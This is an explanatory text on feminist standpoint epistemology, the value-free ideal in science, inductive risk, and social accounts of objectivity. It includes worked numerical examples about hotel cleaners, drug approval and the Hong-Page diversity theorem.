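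### Ranking without neutral ground

Rival groups can't count on finding an equivalent of the neutron stars. Ashton thinks that if no neutral ranking is available, standpoint theorists would lose very little by admitting it, because they are already relativists about justification.

The argument uses three claims that the philosopher Martin Kusch treats as components of relativism: beliefs are justified only relative to a system or practice, there is more than one such system, and there is no neutral way to rank them. Standpoint theorists accept the first two when they say that justification depends on socially situated perspectives. They must then accept the third, because any ranking would also need to be justified.

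This doesn't mean that all standpoints are equally good. Like Haraway, Ashton thinks that only someone outside every standpoint could call them equal. That leaves a cautious relativism, which Haraway's argument failed to refute. On this view, a cleaner may say that her standpoint is better than the manager's and give reasons, as long as she doesn't present those reasons as neutral.

Harding worried that powerful people would dismiss the claims of the oppressed as merely relative. In *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, Ashton (2020) answers that the claims of the powerful are relative too, so the charge gives them no advantage. Ashton adds that relative justification would be inferior only if a better kind of justification existed.

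Ashton also takes up Massimi's idea that people with one perspective can check whether people with a different perspective meet the standards those people set for themselves. Suppose the managers measure success by how few working days the hotel loses to injury. The cleaners may be able to show that the managers' policies do badly by that measure, without first persuading anyone to adopt the cleaners' standards.

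This position is coherent and far from "anything goes". But if the cleaners do come out ahead by the managers' own measure, the two sides share a standard. That standard is neutral enough for checking a clock, which doesn't require a view from nowhere. If the two sides share no relevant standards, each can rank itself first, and Ashton's relativism gives neither a reason to reconsider.

It is also doubtful that standpoint theorists are committed to the premise Ashton needs. A cleaner's position may give her evidence that the manager lacks, so the two are justified in believing different things. They could still agree on how to weigh evidence and that the person with more of it is better placed. Relativism follows only if their positions also determine which standards are correct, and do so for every belief, including beliefs about standpoints. The usual examples of what marginalized people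 notice don't establish a claim that strong.

Ashton's relativism is about justification, not truth, so one standpoint can be better than another even when nobody can prove it. Just as a clock can keep good time whether or not anyone has checked it, the cleaners' team may be more reliable than the managers' even if the two sides never agree on a test.

### What a new viewpoint makes available

Someone who knows that a standpoint is reliable must still decide what to do with the beliefs she already holds. Saint-Croix addresses this with tools from formal logic. Like Toole, she compares a standpoint to expertise, which improves people's grasp of what their evidence supports. A Muslim woman in the United States, for example, may learn that a certain look indicates prejudice. People can be wrong about what their evidence supports, like a flat-Earther who cites the flat bottoms of clouds. Unlike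 a relativist, Saint-Croix assumes that there are objective facts about what evidence supports. Experts on a subject grasp more of these facts, and more accurately, than most people in their community.

In her model, each claim is the set of possibilities in which it is true. A person combines as many of the claims she trusts as she can without contradiction. If some of them conflict, there will be several ways to do this, and she believes only what is true on all of them. Suppose one friend says that the book you will like best is either *The Hobbit* or *1984*, and another says that it is either *1984* or *Jurassic Park*:

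{*The Hobbit*, *1984*} ∩ {*1984*, *Jurassic Park*} = {*1984*}

If you trust both friends, you should believe that it will be *1984*, although neither told you so. Trusting two viewpoints can therefore justify a conclusion that neither supports alone.

It can also unsettle a belief. Suppose that back pain in a hotel has exactly one main cause, which is the mattresses, the vacuum cleaners or the cleaners' age. A newly hired cleaner trusts the hotel's doctor, who blames age and cites two trials. New vacuum cleaners made no difference, which leaves mattresses or age. Lighter mattresses made no difference, which leaves vacuum cleaners or age. Her colleagues say that the equipment is to blame, meaning either the mattresses or the vacuum cleaners. Saint-Croix's model allows four ways of taking up their standpoint:

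| What the new cleaner does | What she keeps from the doctor | What she believes about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts her colleagues as well as the doctor | The verdict and both trials | Undecided among all three |
| Also stops trusting any viewpoint that contradicts theirs | Nothing | The equipment |
| Treats age as impossible | Both trials, reinterpreted to exclude age | The equipment, whatever she learns later |
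| Drops only the single claims that contradict theirs | Both trials, but not the verdict | Undecided among all three |

In the last case she stays undecided because her colleagues' view is compatible with each trial alone but not with both together. She discounts the doctor's opinion but keeps the doctor's data.

Saint-Croix prefers this last option because an expert should be able to consider that she might be wrong, and someone who treats age as impossible can't consider that. She allows that there may be political reasons for the stricter attitude, for example when most of the other views a woman trusts imply that she isn't fit to take part in the inquiry. But the stricter attitude would defeat any attempt to rank standpoints by their record, because a cleaner who has thrown out the trials, or who can't accept what they suggest, would find it very hard to discover that her colleagues had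 made a mistake.

In this model, people either trust a viewpoint or they don't. *Activist Epistemology* (Saint-Croix 2024) offers a version in which they can give some frameworks priority over others. The new cleaner would still have to decide whether her colleagues or the doctor deserved priority. In earlier work, Saint-Croix suggests that people who can't follow an expert's reasoning should track how often the expert turns out to be right. The cleaner could start by asking who had been right about the last few changes of equipment.

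## Political and moral values in research

Suppose a team of researchers studies a hotel by starting from the cleaners' complaints. The cleaners' union pays the researchers, and they believe that hotels treat cleaners unjustly. A good record may convince the hotel's manager that they usually get their facts right, but he may still object that their research is partisan, whether or not it is also limited.

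### The value-free ideal

Many people think that scientists should keep their politics and morals out of their work. Philosophers call a restricted version of this view the value-free ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ideal is that scientists should strive to minimize the influence of contextual values on scientific reasoning, for instance when gathering evidence and assessing or accepting theories. Contextual values are moral, political, social and personal ones, such as justice or pleasure. The ideal doesn't exclude epistemic values, such as accuracy, scope and simplicity. For example, a researcher who draws a curve through her data often has to choose between a simple curve and one that fits more closely, and she can make this choice without being partisan.

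The sociologist Max Weber distinguished four stages at which values might affect research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer and using the results. The ideal of value-free research applies only to gathering evidence and accepting an answer. A union may therefore pay for a study of mattresses because it cares about cleaners, and use the results to campaign for lighter mattresses. Researchers may also rule out cruel or deceptive methods on moral grounds, but they must not classify an injury as work-related to help the campaign.

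In 1999 the philosopher Hugh Lacey divided value freedom into three parts:

- **Impartiality:** scientists accept a theory only for its evidence and its other epistemic merits.
- **Neutrality:** scientific theories make no value judgements. Elizabeth Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, takes this to mean that theories neither presuppose moral and political values nor support them.
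- **Autonomy:** the desire for knowledge determines what scientists study, not outside interests.

Research can have one of these features without the others. The union's study lacks autonomy, because the union chose the topic, but the researchers may still be impartial about the answer. Their conclusion that heavy mattresses harm cleaners may not be neutral, since "harm" implies something bad, but the evidence could convince a manager who doesn't care about the cleaners. Impartiality matters most for tracking the truth. Lacey's concept of autonomy is stricter than the value-free ideal, which lets moral concerns determine what scientists study.

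Koskinen reports that almost all philosophers of science have rejected the idea that objectivity means freedom from values. Some of their arguments are much better than others.

### The paradox of bias

Feminist critics have often faulted research for its sexist bias, and many of them recommend research guided by feminist values. This looks inconsistent:

1. It is a fault in research if values bias it.
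2. Feminist values bias the research they guide.
3. Therefore, it is a fault in research if feminist values guide it.

The critics could reject the first premise, but then they seem to lose their objection to sexist research. In 1993, the philosopher Louise Antony answered this paradox of bias by arguing that bias as such is not a fault, since people could not learn anything without some biases. The sentences that a child hears, for example, are compatible with countless grammars, and she can learn her language only because she is disposed to consider some grammars and ignore the rest. Antony concluded that we should judge biases by whether they lead us towards the truth, and that this is an empirical question.

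Her answer removes the inconsistency. Feminists can object to sexist assumptions because those assumptions led scientists to false conclusions, not just because they were biases. But feminist values must then also be judged by whether they lead to true conclusions, and being morally right doesn't guarantee that they do. We also need some way to find the truth that doesn't rely on the bias we are testing.

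The same value can help at one step of a study and do damage at another. Sympathy for cleaners may lead a researcher to ask about pain that nobody has reported to management. It may also lead her to accept every cleaner's explanation of that pain without checking it. We therefore need to assess what sympathy does at each step rather than judge it a good or bad bias overall.

### Whether values may fill the gap

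One argument against the value-free ideal starts from underdetermination, the gap between evidence and theory. Anderson's summary of it has roughly these steps:

1. Evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions.
2. The evidence leaves scientists some choice of background assumptions.
3. No principle of logic or method prevents them from choosing assumptions that fit their moral or political values.
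4. Therefore, feminist scientists may choose assumptions that fit feminist values.

Anderson, who defends feminist research, objects that this argument gives no way to tell legitimate uses of values from illegitimate ones. Sexists could use it as easily as feminists, and it would have allowed a 16th-century astronomer to assume that the stars were near because he found a stationary Earth more pious.

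The argument's weak point is its premise that no principle of method stops researchers from letting their values settle what the evidence leaves open. Scientists should not be more confident than their evidence allows, so a gap in the evidence is a reason to be less confident. Suppose cleaners' complaints of pain at a hotel fall by half after it buys new mattresses. Either fewer cleaners are in pain or fewer dare to complain. A researcher who sympathizes with the managers may prefer the first explanation, and one who sympathizes with the cleaners the second, but neither researcher's sympathy is evidence of why complaints fell. Both can report the fall, say what would follow from each explanation, and ask the cleaners.

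According to Koskinen, the philosopher Helen Longino argues that no purely epistemic rule determines which background assumptions scientists should choose, so we can't guarantee that social or political values have not affected the choice. Longino adds that even a preference for simple theories may have political sources. She contrasts simplicity with ontological heterogeneity, a preference for theories that include many different kinds of thing.

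Longino gives scientists a good reason to look for values they haven't noticed in their own assumptions. But an influence isn't legitimate just because it is hard to exclude. It can still be worth reducing, just as doctors wash their hands even though they can't guarantee that an operating theatre is free of germs.

### Inductive risk

Sometimes people have to act before the evidence is complete, so they can't leave a question open. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, based an argument on this that is much harder to answer:

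1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore, scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared a drug that may contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We would want much better evidence before accepting that the drug is harmless than that the buckles are sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

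Suppose the evidence makes it 90% probable that a drug is safe. On some scale of harm, wrongly accepting that it is safe would cost 100, because patients would die, and wrongly rejecting it would cost 5, because patients would have to use a slightly worse drug. If *p* is the probability that the drug is safe, the expected cost of accepting it is 100(1 − *p*) and the expected cost of rejecting it is 5*p*. Accepting is better only if:

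100(1 − *p*) < 5*p*, which means *p* > 100/105, or about 95%

At a probability of 90%, accepting the drug has an expected loss of 10 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 4.5, so we should reject it. If the possible side effects were milder and the loss from wrongly accepting the drug were only 20, the threshold for accepting it would be 20/25, or 80%. Accepting it would then have an expected loss of 2, so we should accept it on the same evidence.

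The consequences of error change the decision to accept a hypothesis but not its probability. A company that hopes to sell the drug has no reason to raise its estimate from 90% to 97%, however much money is at stake. *Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga, 2023) follows Heather Douglas in describing this as a distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. Values play a direct role when they affect researchers' confidence in a hypothesis, and an indirect role when they affect how much confidence researchers need before accepting it. Rudner's argument supports only the indirect role.

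People may also disagree about the harms. A patient with no other treatment might put the harm of wrongly rejecting the drug at 50. Her threshold would be 100/150, or about 67%, so she would accept it. More data about the drug won't settle whether 50 is a better figure than 5.

In 1960 the philosopher Isaac Levi replied that scientists don't have to weigh the consequences of being wrong, because they commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference when they join it. They might, for instance, reject a statistical hypothesis whenever results as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time if it were true. This spares the individual scientist a decision, but somebody still had to choose 5%, and it would be strange to choose the same standard for research on poisons and research on belt buckles.

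### Leaving the decision to others

In the best-known reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that other people can decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is free of the virus doesn't specify who will receive it, so there is no single answer to how serious a mistake would be. The evidence may be good enough to inject the vaccine into pet monkeys but not into children. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people use them for so many purposes.

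In the drug example, the researchers would report 90% and stop. They could also add that anyone should accept the drug if wrongly accepting it would be less than nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, since 90% is nine times 10%. Both doctors could agree with everything in the report, even though the one who rates wrong acceptance at 100 and wrong rejection at 5 would reject the drug, because 100 is twenty times 5, and the one who rates them at 20 and 5 would accept it.

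Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 90%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so must still make a value judgement about whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Even if being 90% confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence, researchers still have to decide when to stop checking their calculations and publish a figure that other people will rely on.

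Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the judgements begin even earlier, when scientists describe their data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of researchers looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. If pathologists miss too many tumours, dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators will be too lenient, whereas seeing tumours that aren't there will make regulators too strict. Douglas concludes that a pathologist who is unsure about a slide has to consider which mistake would be worse.

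Menon and Stegenga reply that the pathologists could probably have agreed on a more basic description of the slides that didn't mention toxicity. Their dispute would then be about what to infer from it. This may be possible, but regulators don't know what to make of a description of liver cells. As Douglas points out, policymakers need scientists to interpret the data for them.

A pathologist's caution need not bias the comparison between groups if she applies the same standard to every slide. If she counts doubtful cases as tumours, she will probably find more tumours in the control group too. Being stricter with some groups than with others would bias the comparison, and she can prevent this by examining the slides without knowing which rats received dioxin. She still has to decide how to classify doubtful slides, but she can't use those decisions to favour the result she wants.

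The philosopher Gregor Betz defends a version of Jeffrey's reply in which scientists make their reports vaguer until people with different values can all accept them. Instead of 90%, they might report a probability between 85% and 94%. That range is precise enough to reject the drug if the threshold is 95% and accept it if the threshold is 80%. But as Menon and Stegenga note, a report can become too vague to guide action. If the narrowest range everyone could accept were 75% to 97%, the report would settle neither decision.

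Hoyningen-Huene has a different objection to Jeffrey, which is that scientists also act on hypotheses in their own laboratories. Before running an experiment, they have to accept that it won't blow up the building, and they can't leave that decision to a policymaker. The extreme case is the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and none of those present at the first discussion put the chance above about one in three million. That would normally have been low enough to ignore, but not when being wrong meant destroying the Earth.

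Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses is still good when researchers can state a probability and someone else has to act on it. The objections show that scientists can't follow this advice in every case, but they don't justify giving a verdict that hides a judgment about which errors are worse when scientists could have reported the probability.

### Values for the questions, evidence for the answers

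Anderson proposes that values may guide researchers to questions, concepts and methods, but that evidence must determine which answers are more likely to be true. Her example is *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues.

Defenders of the traditional family think that children do best when their parents stay married and live together. The members of Stewart's team were feminists and critical of that model, but they weren't sure what to think of divorce. It might free women from oppressive marriages, or it might let men abandon their wives. According to Anderson, the two sets of values led to different research at several stages:

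| Stage | Guided by traditional family values | Stewart's team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does divorce harm parents and children? | How do its effects vary between people and over time? |
| Idea of divorce | A sudden loss that breaks up the family | A long process that transforms the family and brings both losses and chances to grow |
| Data | Mainly bad outcomes, such as illness and poverty | Such outcomes, and also how people felt about the changes in their lives |
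| Analysis | The average effect | Also how the effect differs between families |

These choices affected what the team could find. Other researchers had shown that women were usually poorer after a divorce. Stewart's team found that many of these women were nevertheless pleased with the change in their finances, because they now controlled the money they had. Both findings can be true, but a study that recorded only incomes would have missed the second.

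Overall, children who were better at seeing things from another person's point of view adjusted to divorce no better or worse than other children. But they adjusted better than others when their parents fought a lot and worse when their parents fought little, a pattern that the average had concealed. Anderson suggests that perceptive children could understand why parents who fought had separated, but were confused when they had seen no fighting.

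None of this guaranteed results that feminists would like. The team asked whether people had grown since their divorce, and 70% of the women judged that their personalities had improved. If most had felt damaged, their answers to the same question would have shown it. Some children seemed to suffer when their fathers visited regularly, which the team did not want to find. Many of the effects the team looked for turned out not to exist.

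When the team examined the unwelcome result about fathers more closely, they found that regular visits did harm when the parents were still fighting. They then realized it would be unfair to dig deeper only into results they disliked, so they went back to one they had welcomed, that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. This was true of mothers who had worked before the divorce, but mothers who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job.

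Treating welcome and unwelcome results alike is an excellent rule, but the more effects researchers look for, the more likely they are to find one by chance. If they look for twenty effects that don't exist, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing by accident, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An explanation found this way needs testing on new families. The 70% figure is good evidence of how the women saw themselves, but weaker evidence that divorce helped them, because people may want to believe that a painful decision did them good, and some of the women might have grown just as much if they had stayed married.

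Anderson goes further and claims that the team's values were fruitful partly because they were *right*. In her view, people have some authority to judge their own well-being, so researchers who ask them will learn more about it. This is plausible for questions about well-being, which nobody can study without some idea of what is good for people. It is less convincing for the analysis of differences between families. The useful assumption there was that divorce affects people differently, which someone who disapproves of all divorce could also accept.

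### A test for wishful thinking

Anderson's test is whether values "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". To apply it, we can use the sensitivity condition and ask which result would have counted against the conclusion the researchers favoured, and whether their method would have produced that result if the conclusion had been false.

The test separates three things that people call bias. First, research may reveal only some aspects of what it studies, as a study of the genes that cause cancer reveals little about the role of diet. Anderson regards this as inevitable and harmless, as long as nobody mistakes the part for the whole. Second, research may be more likely to find evidence for one side of a controversy than for the other. That makes it less useful for settling the controversy, but what it finds may still be true. Third, research may be rigged to confirm its hypothesis, and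 only this fails the test.

Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist, argued that divorce scars children for life, and critics objected that her sample came from a clinic. If only struggling children go to a clinic, every child seen there will be struggling, whether such children make up 10% or 60% of all children with divorced parents. Anderson traces the mistake to the sample, not to the negative view of divorce. Stewart's team used divorce court records, which include people who never sought help. More mothers than fathers agreed to take part, so the team analysed the two groups separately.

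People are more likely to engage in wishful thinking about claims that support their political demands than about whether those demands have already been met. Feminists, for example, may be tempted to believe that a lack of natural ability does not explain why so few women are political leaders. Their belief that women *ought* to be free from violence doesn't tempt them to believe that women already are. Likewise, researchers who work for a cleaners' union have no motive to conclude that the cleaners are fine, so they should take most care over evidence that the job caused the cleaners' pain.

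Anderson thinks critics of feminist research are really worried about dogmatism, the refusal to change one's mind whatever the evidence. She replies that people can hold values without being dogmatic. For example, someone who longs for a career in politics and then finds the life miserable has learned something about whether it is a good life for her. But even a dogmatist can do research that passes the test if she commits herself to a fair sample and lets others publish the result, and an open-minded person can fail it if she recruits her subjects at a clinic.

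### The case for value freedom

In 1993, the philosopher Susan Haack objected to feminist science. According to Anderson, Haack argued that researchers with political aims will close their minds to any evidence or argument that doesn't lead where they want to go. Haack also relied on the principle that no statement of fact logically entails a value judgement. Anderson answers that evidence doesn't logically entail scientific theories either, yet it can support them. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't address Haack's worry about closed minds. Stewart's team shows that politically committed researchers can report what they didn't want to find, but one careful team can't show how common this is.

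Menon and Stegenga offer probably the best recent defence of the value-free ideal. They grant, for the sake of argument, that research can never be completely free of values and that it might be worse if it were, but they still hold that "scientists should act as if science should be value-free". In their view, researchers should try to remove as many "bifurcation points" as they can, which are points where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence.

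The drug example has a bifurcation point because, at a probability of 90%, the person with a threshold of 95% rejects the drug and the one with a threshold of 80% accepts it. A further trial might raise the probability to 97%, so that both would accept the drug, or lower it to 70%, so that both would reject it. Researchers could also report the probability and defer the decision, as Jeffrey recommended. Either way, their conclusion would no longer depend on whose values they used.

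Menon and Stegenga argue that researchers should aim for no influence from values, even if they can't achieve it, rather than for as little as is practical. They compare this to looking for treasure buried in a featureless desert. The only landmark is a red rock that nobody can reach, and the treasure lies at the nearest point to it that people can reach. The best way to find the treasure is to walk towards the rock. Similarly, researchers can't know in advance how far they will be able to reduce the influence of values, because someone may invent a better method. For instance, before R. A. Fisher introduced randomized experiments in the 20th century, few people could have imagined how much bias these experiments would remove.

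Critics of the ideal dispute the story's assumption that getting closer to the rock is always an improvement until something blocks the way. Menon and Stegenga reply that the drawbacks of getting closer, such as delaying a treatment that people urgently need, count as obstacles. This makes their position reasonable, but also brings it close to their opponents' position. Longino wants researchers with different values to expose one another's assumptions, and Menon and Stegenga welcome this as a way to find bifurcation points. Their ideal also permits most of what Stewart's team did, because it restricts only the step from evidence to conclusion.

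Some of the disagreement about value-free science is about which ideal people have in mind. In the 2025 chapter *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott explains that people have promoted value freedom for different reasons. Some wanted to protect science from states and churches, while others wanted to guard against scientists' personal interests or to hide the social side of scientific work. These aims lead to different versions of the ideal, and an objection to one version may not apply to another.

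The most persuasive reason for the ideal, at least in research that informs public decisions, is democratic. If scientists announce that a drug is unsafe without revealing that they rated the harm of wrongly accepting it at 100, they have chosen for people who might have rated it at 20. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, similarly argues that moral and political values should play no part when scientists address the public. This is a reason for scientists to disclose their value judgements and leave them to others where possible, but it doesn't show that such judgements always lead to error.

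Hoyningen-Huene's defence of objectivity depends less on value freedom. He accepts that inductive risk brings moral values into the core of science, but he regards value freedom as only a means to objectivity, so values undermine objectivity only if they distort the result. He argues that inductive risk does the opposite, because fear of a disaster makes scientists demand more evidence, never less, as it did before the bomb test.

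The claim that moral values never lead researchers to demand less evidence is doubtful. Douglas points out that emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, so they act on weaker evidence when delay is dangerous. Hoyningen-Huene would probably reply that these doctors act on a hypothesis without accepting it scientifically, since he says that doctors who try an unproven treatment have left the confines of science. But this reply relies on separating acceptance from action, much as Jeffrey did. Hoyningen-Huene's more general point still holds, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms but doesn't change the probability that anyone is having a heart attack.

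He sees a greater danger in the freedom to choose topics, which the ideal allows. For much of the 19th century, historians wrote mainly about politicians, diplomats and generals. Even if each book was as objective as possible, together they gave a misleading picture of the past because hardly anyone was studying ordinary life. If hotels pay for nearly all research on hotel work, that research could give a similarly misleading picture of cleaners, even if every researcher is impartial.

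## Objectivity through criticism among people who differ

Helen Longino holds that objectivity belongs to communities of researchers and not mainly to individuals. Her account suits cases where a whole field is misleading because of who paid for it, since checking each researcher for impartiality would not reveal the problem.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Longino's argument starts from the background assumptions that researchers need to interpret evidence, such as the assumption that cleaners in pain complain. Evidence for that assumption depends on further assumptions, and eventually researchers reach some for which they have no evidence. They may have accepted these because of their politics or tastes without realizing it, and nobody can step outside all perspectives to pick the right ones. Longino concludes that only criticism from other people can check such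 preferences.

"Only" is too strong. An investigator working alone could ask a few cleaners and discover that those in pain don't always complain. But she has to think of asking, and she is less likely to if it has always seemed obvious to her and her colleagues that cleaners in pain complain.

### Longino's four norms

John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper had also thought that knowledge depends on criticism. Longino adds an account of what a community must be like for criticism to work:

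1. It has public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. It takes up criticism, so that what its members believe changes over time in response to the discussion.
3. It has publicly known standards, which critics can appeal to and which apply to their criticisms too.
4. It maintains a tempered equality of intellectual authority. Members presume that any perspective can contribute, but they may recognize differences in expertise, and people can lose their equal standing if they don't engage with criticism.

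A hotel chain could meet some of these conditions and fail others. It might invite cleaners to a monthly meeting about injuries but never change its views in response. It might promise to act on good evidence without saying what counts as good evidence. Or it might act on an objection from its doctor after ignoring the same objection from a cleaner.

Scientific institutions can fail in these ways too. Peer review gives critics a venue, but the encyclopedia cites a 2013 survey of peer-review research in which Carole Lee and colleagues found evidence of bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige.

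Uptake is the hardest norm to check. We can't measure it by counting how often people change their minds, because a community that gave way to every critic would be gullible. We have to ask whether they changed their minds when the criticism was good, and they may disagree with us about which criticisms were good.

### Harding's strong objectivity

Sandra Harding thought the usual standards of objectivity were too weak. When scientists check one another's work, they can find values and assumptions that differ between them, but they will probably miss any that they all share. Her alternative, which she called strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine the evidence, and to begin their research from the lives of marginalized people.

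Philosophers call this self-examination reflexivity. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inquirers must place themselves "on the same causal plane" as what they study. Suppose researchers suggest that cleaners blame the mattresses because they want compensation. The researchers must also ask why they doubt the cleaners, and whether it matters that a hotel pays for the research team or that none of the team has lifted mattresses for a living. The answers show the researchers which of their own beliefs to check again, but don't settle whether the mattresses are harmless.

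Researchers can begin from marginalized lives without accepting marginalized people's answers. A researcher who follows a cleaner through her day might ask why she skips her breaks, a question that a manager who sees only finished rooms would have no reason to ask. Harding also wants marginalized people to take part in research, because they are more likely to notice when an accepted account reflects the perspective of those in power.

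Longino and Harding therefore agree about a good deal, but they would want different things from a university team that plans to test whether lighter mattresses reduce back pain:

| | Longino | Harding |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Let other people criticize the team's choice | Begin with the cleaners' working day and ask what needs explaining |
| The team's assumptions | Expose them to critics who don't share them | Also investigate how the team came to hold them |
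| Objections | Presume that anyone may have a good one | Seek out the cleaners' objections in particular |
| Success | The wider community has dealt with the good objections | The team can also explain how its own position affected the study |

In *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, Jeong (2024) compares two theories of why science might benefit from including more women and other socially subordinated people. They might help because they differ from existing researchers, or because they are better placed to know certain things. Longino relies mainly on difference and Harding more on advantage. If only difference matters, adding a manager to a team of cleaners would help as much as adding a cleaner to a team of managers. Harding would expect the managers to gain more, at least on subjects such as injuries. Longino has a reason not to assume this, since she thinks arguments for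 ranking standpoints are circular.

### Agreement and truth

People who criticize one another may come to agree, but it is less obvious why they would agree on the truth. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that the truth is the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree. He may have meant that their agreement makes the opinion true, or that reality will eventually lead them to agree. Only the second reading gives a reason to value criticism as a way of finding out how things are.

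According to the encyclopedia, Longino thinks that critical interaction determines what counts as knowledge. This would be a mistake if it meant that a community can't be wrong after a good discussion. Astronomers in the 16th century could have followed all four norms and still agreed that the stars were too near for the Earth to be moving. More discussion couldn't have corrected them without a better instrument.

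A more modest defence is that the norms make a community's beliefs more sensitive to the facts. Suppose a study contains an error, and each of 20 critics has an independent 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 share the assumption that hides the error, so that either all of them notice it or none does, the chance is only 10%. The error is corrected only if the critics can publish their objection and other people act on it. If people act on only half of the good objections they hear, the chance of correcting the error falls from 88% to 44%.

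Longino's norms mostly concern what happens after someone has noticed an error. Whether anyone notices depends on the evidence and on who is looking, so Harding's advice to start from marginalized lives could help a community notice errors. On Koskinen's account, a community that follows such advice is more objective because it has reduced the risk of a shared bias.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that agreement should be the goal. She argues that a community should keep any theory that explains data no other theory can. Even supporters who stubbornly ignore better-supported rivals keep those data from being forgotten. Solomon therefore focuses on how theories and biases are distributed across a community, rather than on how its members discuss them, as Longino does.

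### When differences cancel out

Differences between people can also help when nobody discusses anything. Suppose that *n* people estimate how many minutes it takes to clean a hotel room, and we take the average. Each person's estimate is off by a bias plus some random scatter. If *b* is their average bias and *s* is the standard deviation of the scatter, which is independent for each person, the expected squared error of the average is:

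b² + s²/n

Scatter shrinks as the group grows, because some people's guesses are too high and others' too low. The average bias does not shrink. Suppose that cleaners tend to overestimate the time by 2 minutes, perhaps because they remember the worst rooms, and that *s* is 6:

| Who estimates | Average bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cleaner | +2 | 4 + 36 = 40 |
| 36 cleaners | +2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
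| 3,600 cleaners | +2 | 4 + 0.01 = 4.01 |
| 18 cleaners and 18 managers who lean by −2 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 18 cleaners and 18 trainees who lean by +6 | +4 | 16 + 1 = 17 |

However many cleaners we ask, the error never falls below 4. Replacing half of the 36 cleaners with managers reduces it from 5 to 1, even if the managers' estimates are low because they want to schedule more rooms per shift. Replacing half of them with trainees instead, who are slow because they are new, raises the error to 17. The trainees differ from the cleaners just as much as the managers do, but their errors don't offset the cleaners'.

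The people involved can't tell these two cases apart by looking at their disagreement. The cleaners' and managers' estimates differ by about 4 minutes on average, and so do the cleaners' and trainees'. In both cases the gap shows that at least one group is biased, but it doesn't show which one or in what direction. They would need more evidence, for instance from timing some rooms.

Criticism can do more than averaging if it leads people to look for such evidence. The cleaners may point out that the managers forgot the time spent fetching linen, and the managers can then correct their estimates instead of relying on other people's errors to cancel theirs. But discussion can do harm if everyone adopts the most confident person's estimate, because their errors then no longer cancel out.

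### The diversity theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, offered a well-known mathematical argument for diversity. They imagine people who try to improve a solution to a problem. Each person either makes the solution better or leaves it alone, and members of a group take turns until none of them can improve it further. The theorem assumes that:

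- nobody always finds the best solution;
- for every solution except the best, at least one person can improve it;
- one person does better on average than anyone else.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets these assumptions. We can present it as three engineers who are trying to improve a linen trolley. There are four possible designs, and the table shows what each engineer does with each one:

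| Starting design | Value | Ines | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | Changes it to B | Keeps A | Changes it to B |
| B | 0.50 | Keeps B | Changes it to C | Keeps B |
| C | 0.75 | Changes it to D | Keeps C | Keeps C |
| D | 1.00 | Keeps D | Keeps D | Keeps D |

Over the four starting points, Ines's final designs have an average value of 0.75, while Omar's and Pia's each average about 0.69. Ines is the best engineer, but if she starts with A she gets stuck at B. If she works with Omar, he changes B to C and she changes C to D, so together they always reach the best design. Pia is as good as Omar on her own and also differs from Ines, but she adds nothing to Ines's work because Pia gets stuck at B too.

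According to Hong and Page's theorem, a large enough group drawn at random from such a population will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a larger random draw. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this is nearly trivial, because it assumes an unlimited supply of identical copies of each person. Suppose there are six kinds of problem-solver. Fifty people drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, who together always find the best solution. But if we draw 10,000 people and select the best fifty, we will almost certainly get fifty copies of the single best problem-solver, who all get stuck in the same places. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that everyone together does better than the best problem-solver alone.

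Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page stated it. People might keep exchanging one solution for another that is equally good, without making progress. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value. The objection about copies is more damaging to the theorem's practical use. In a later book, Page advised employers choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants to look for difference and not just pick those with the best scores. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem is about cloned applicants.

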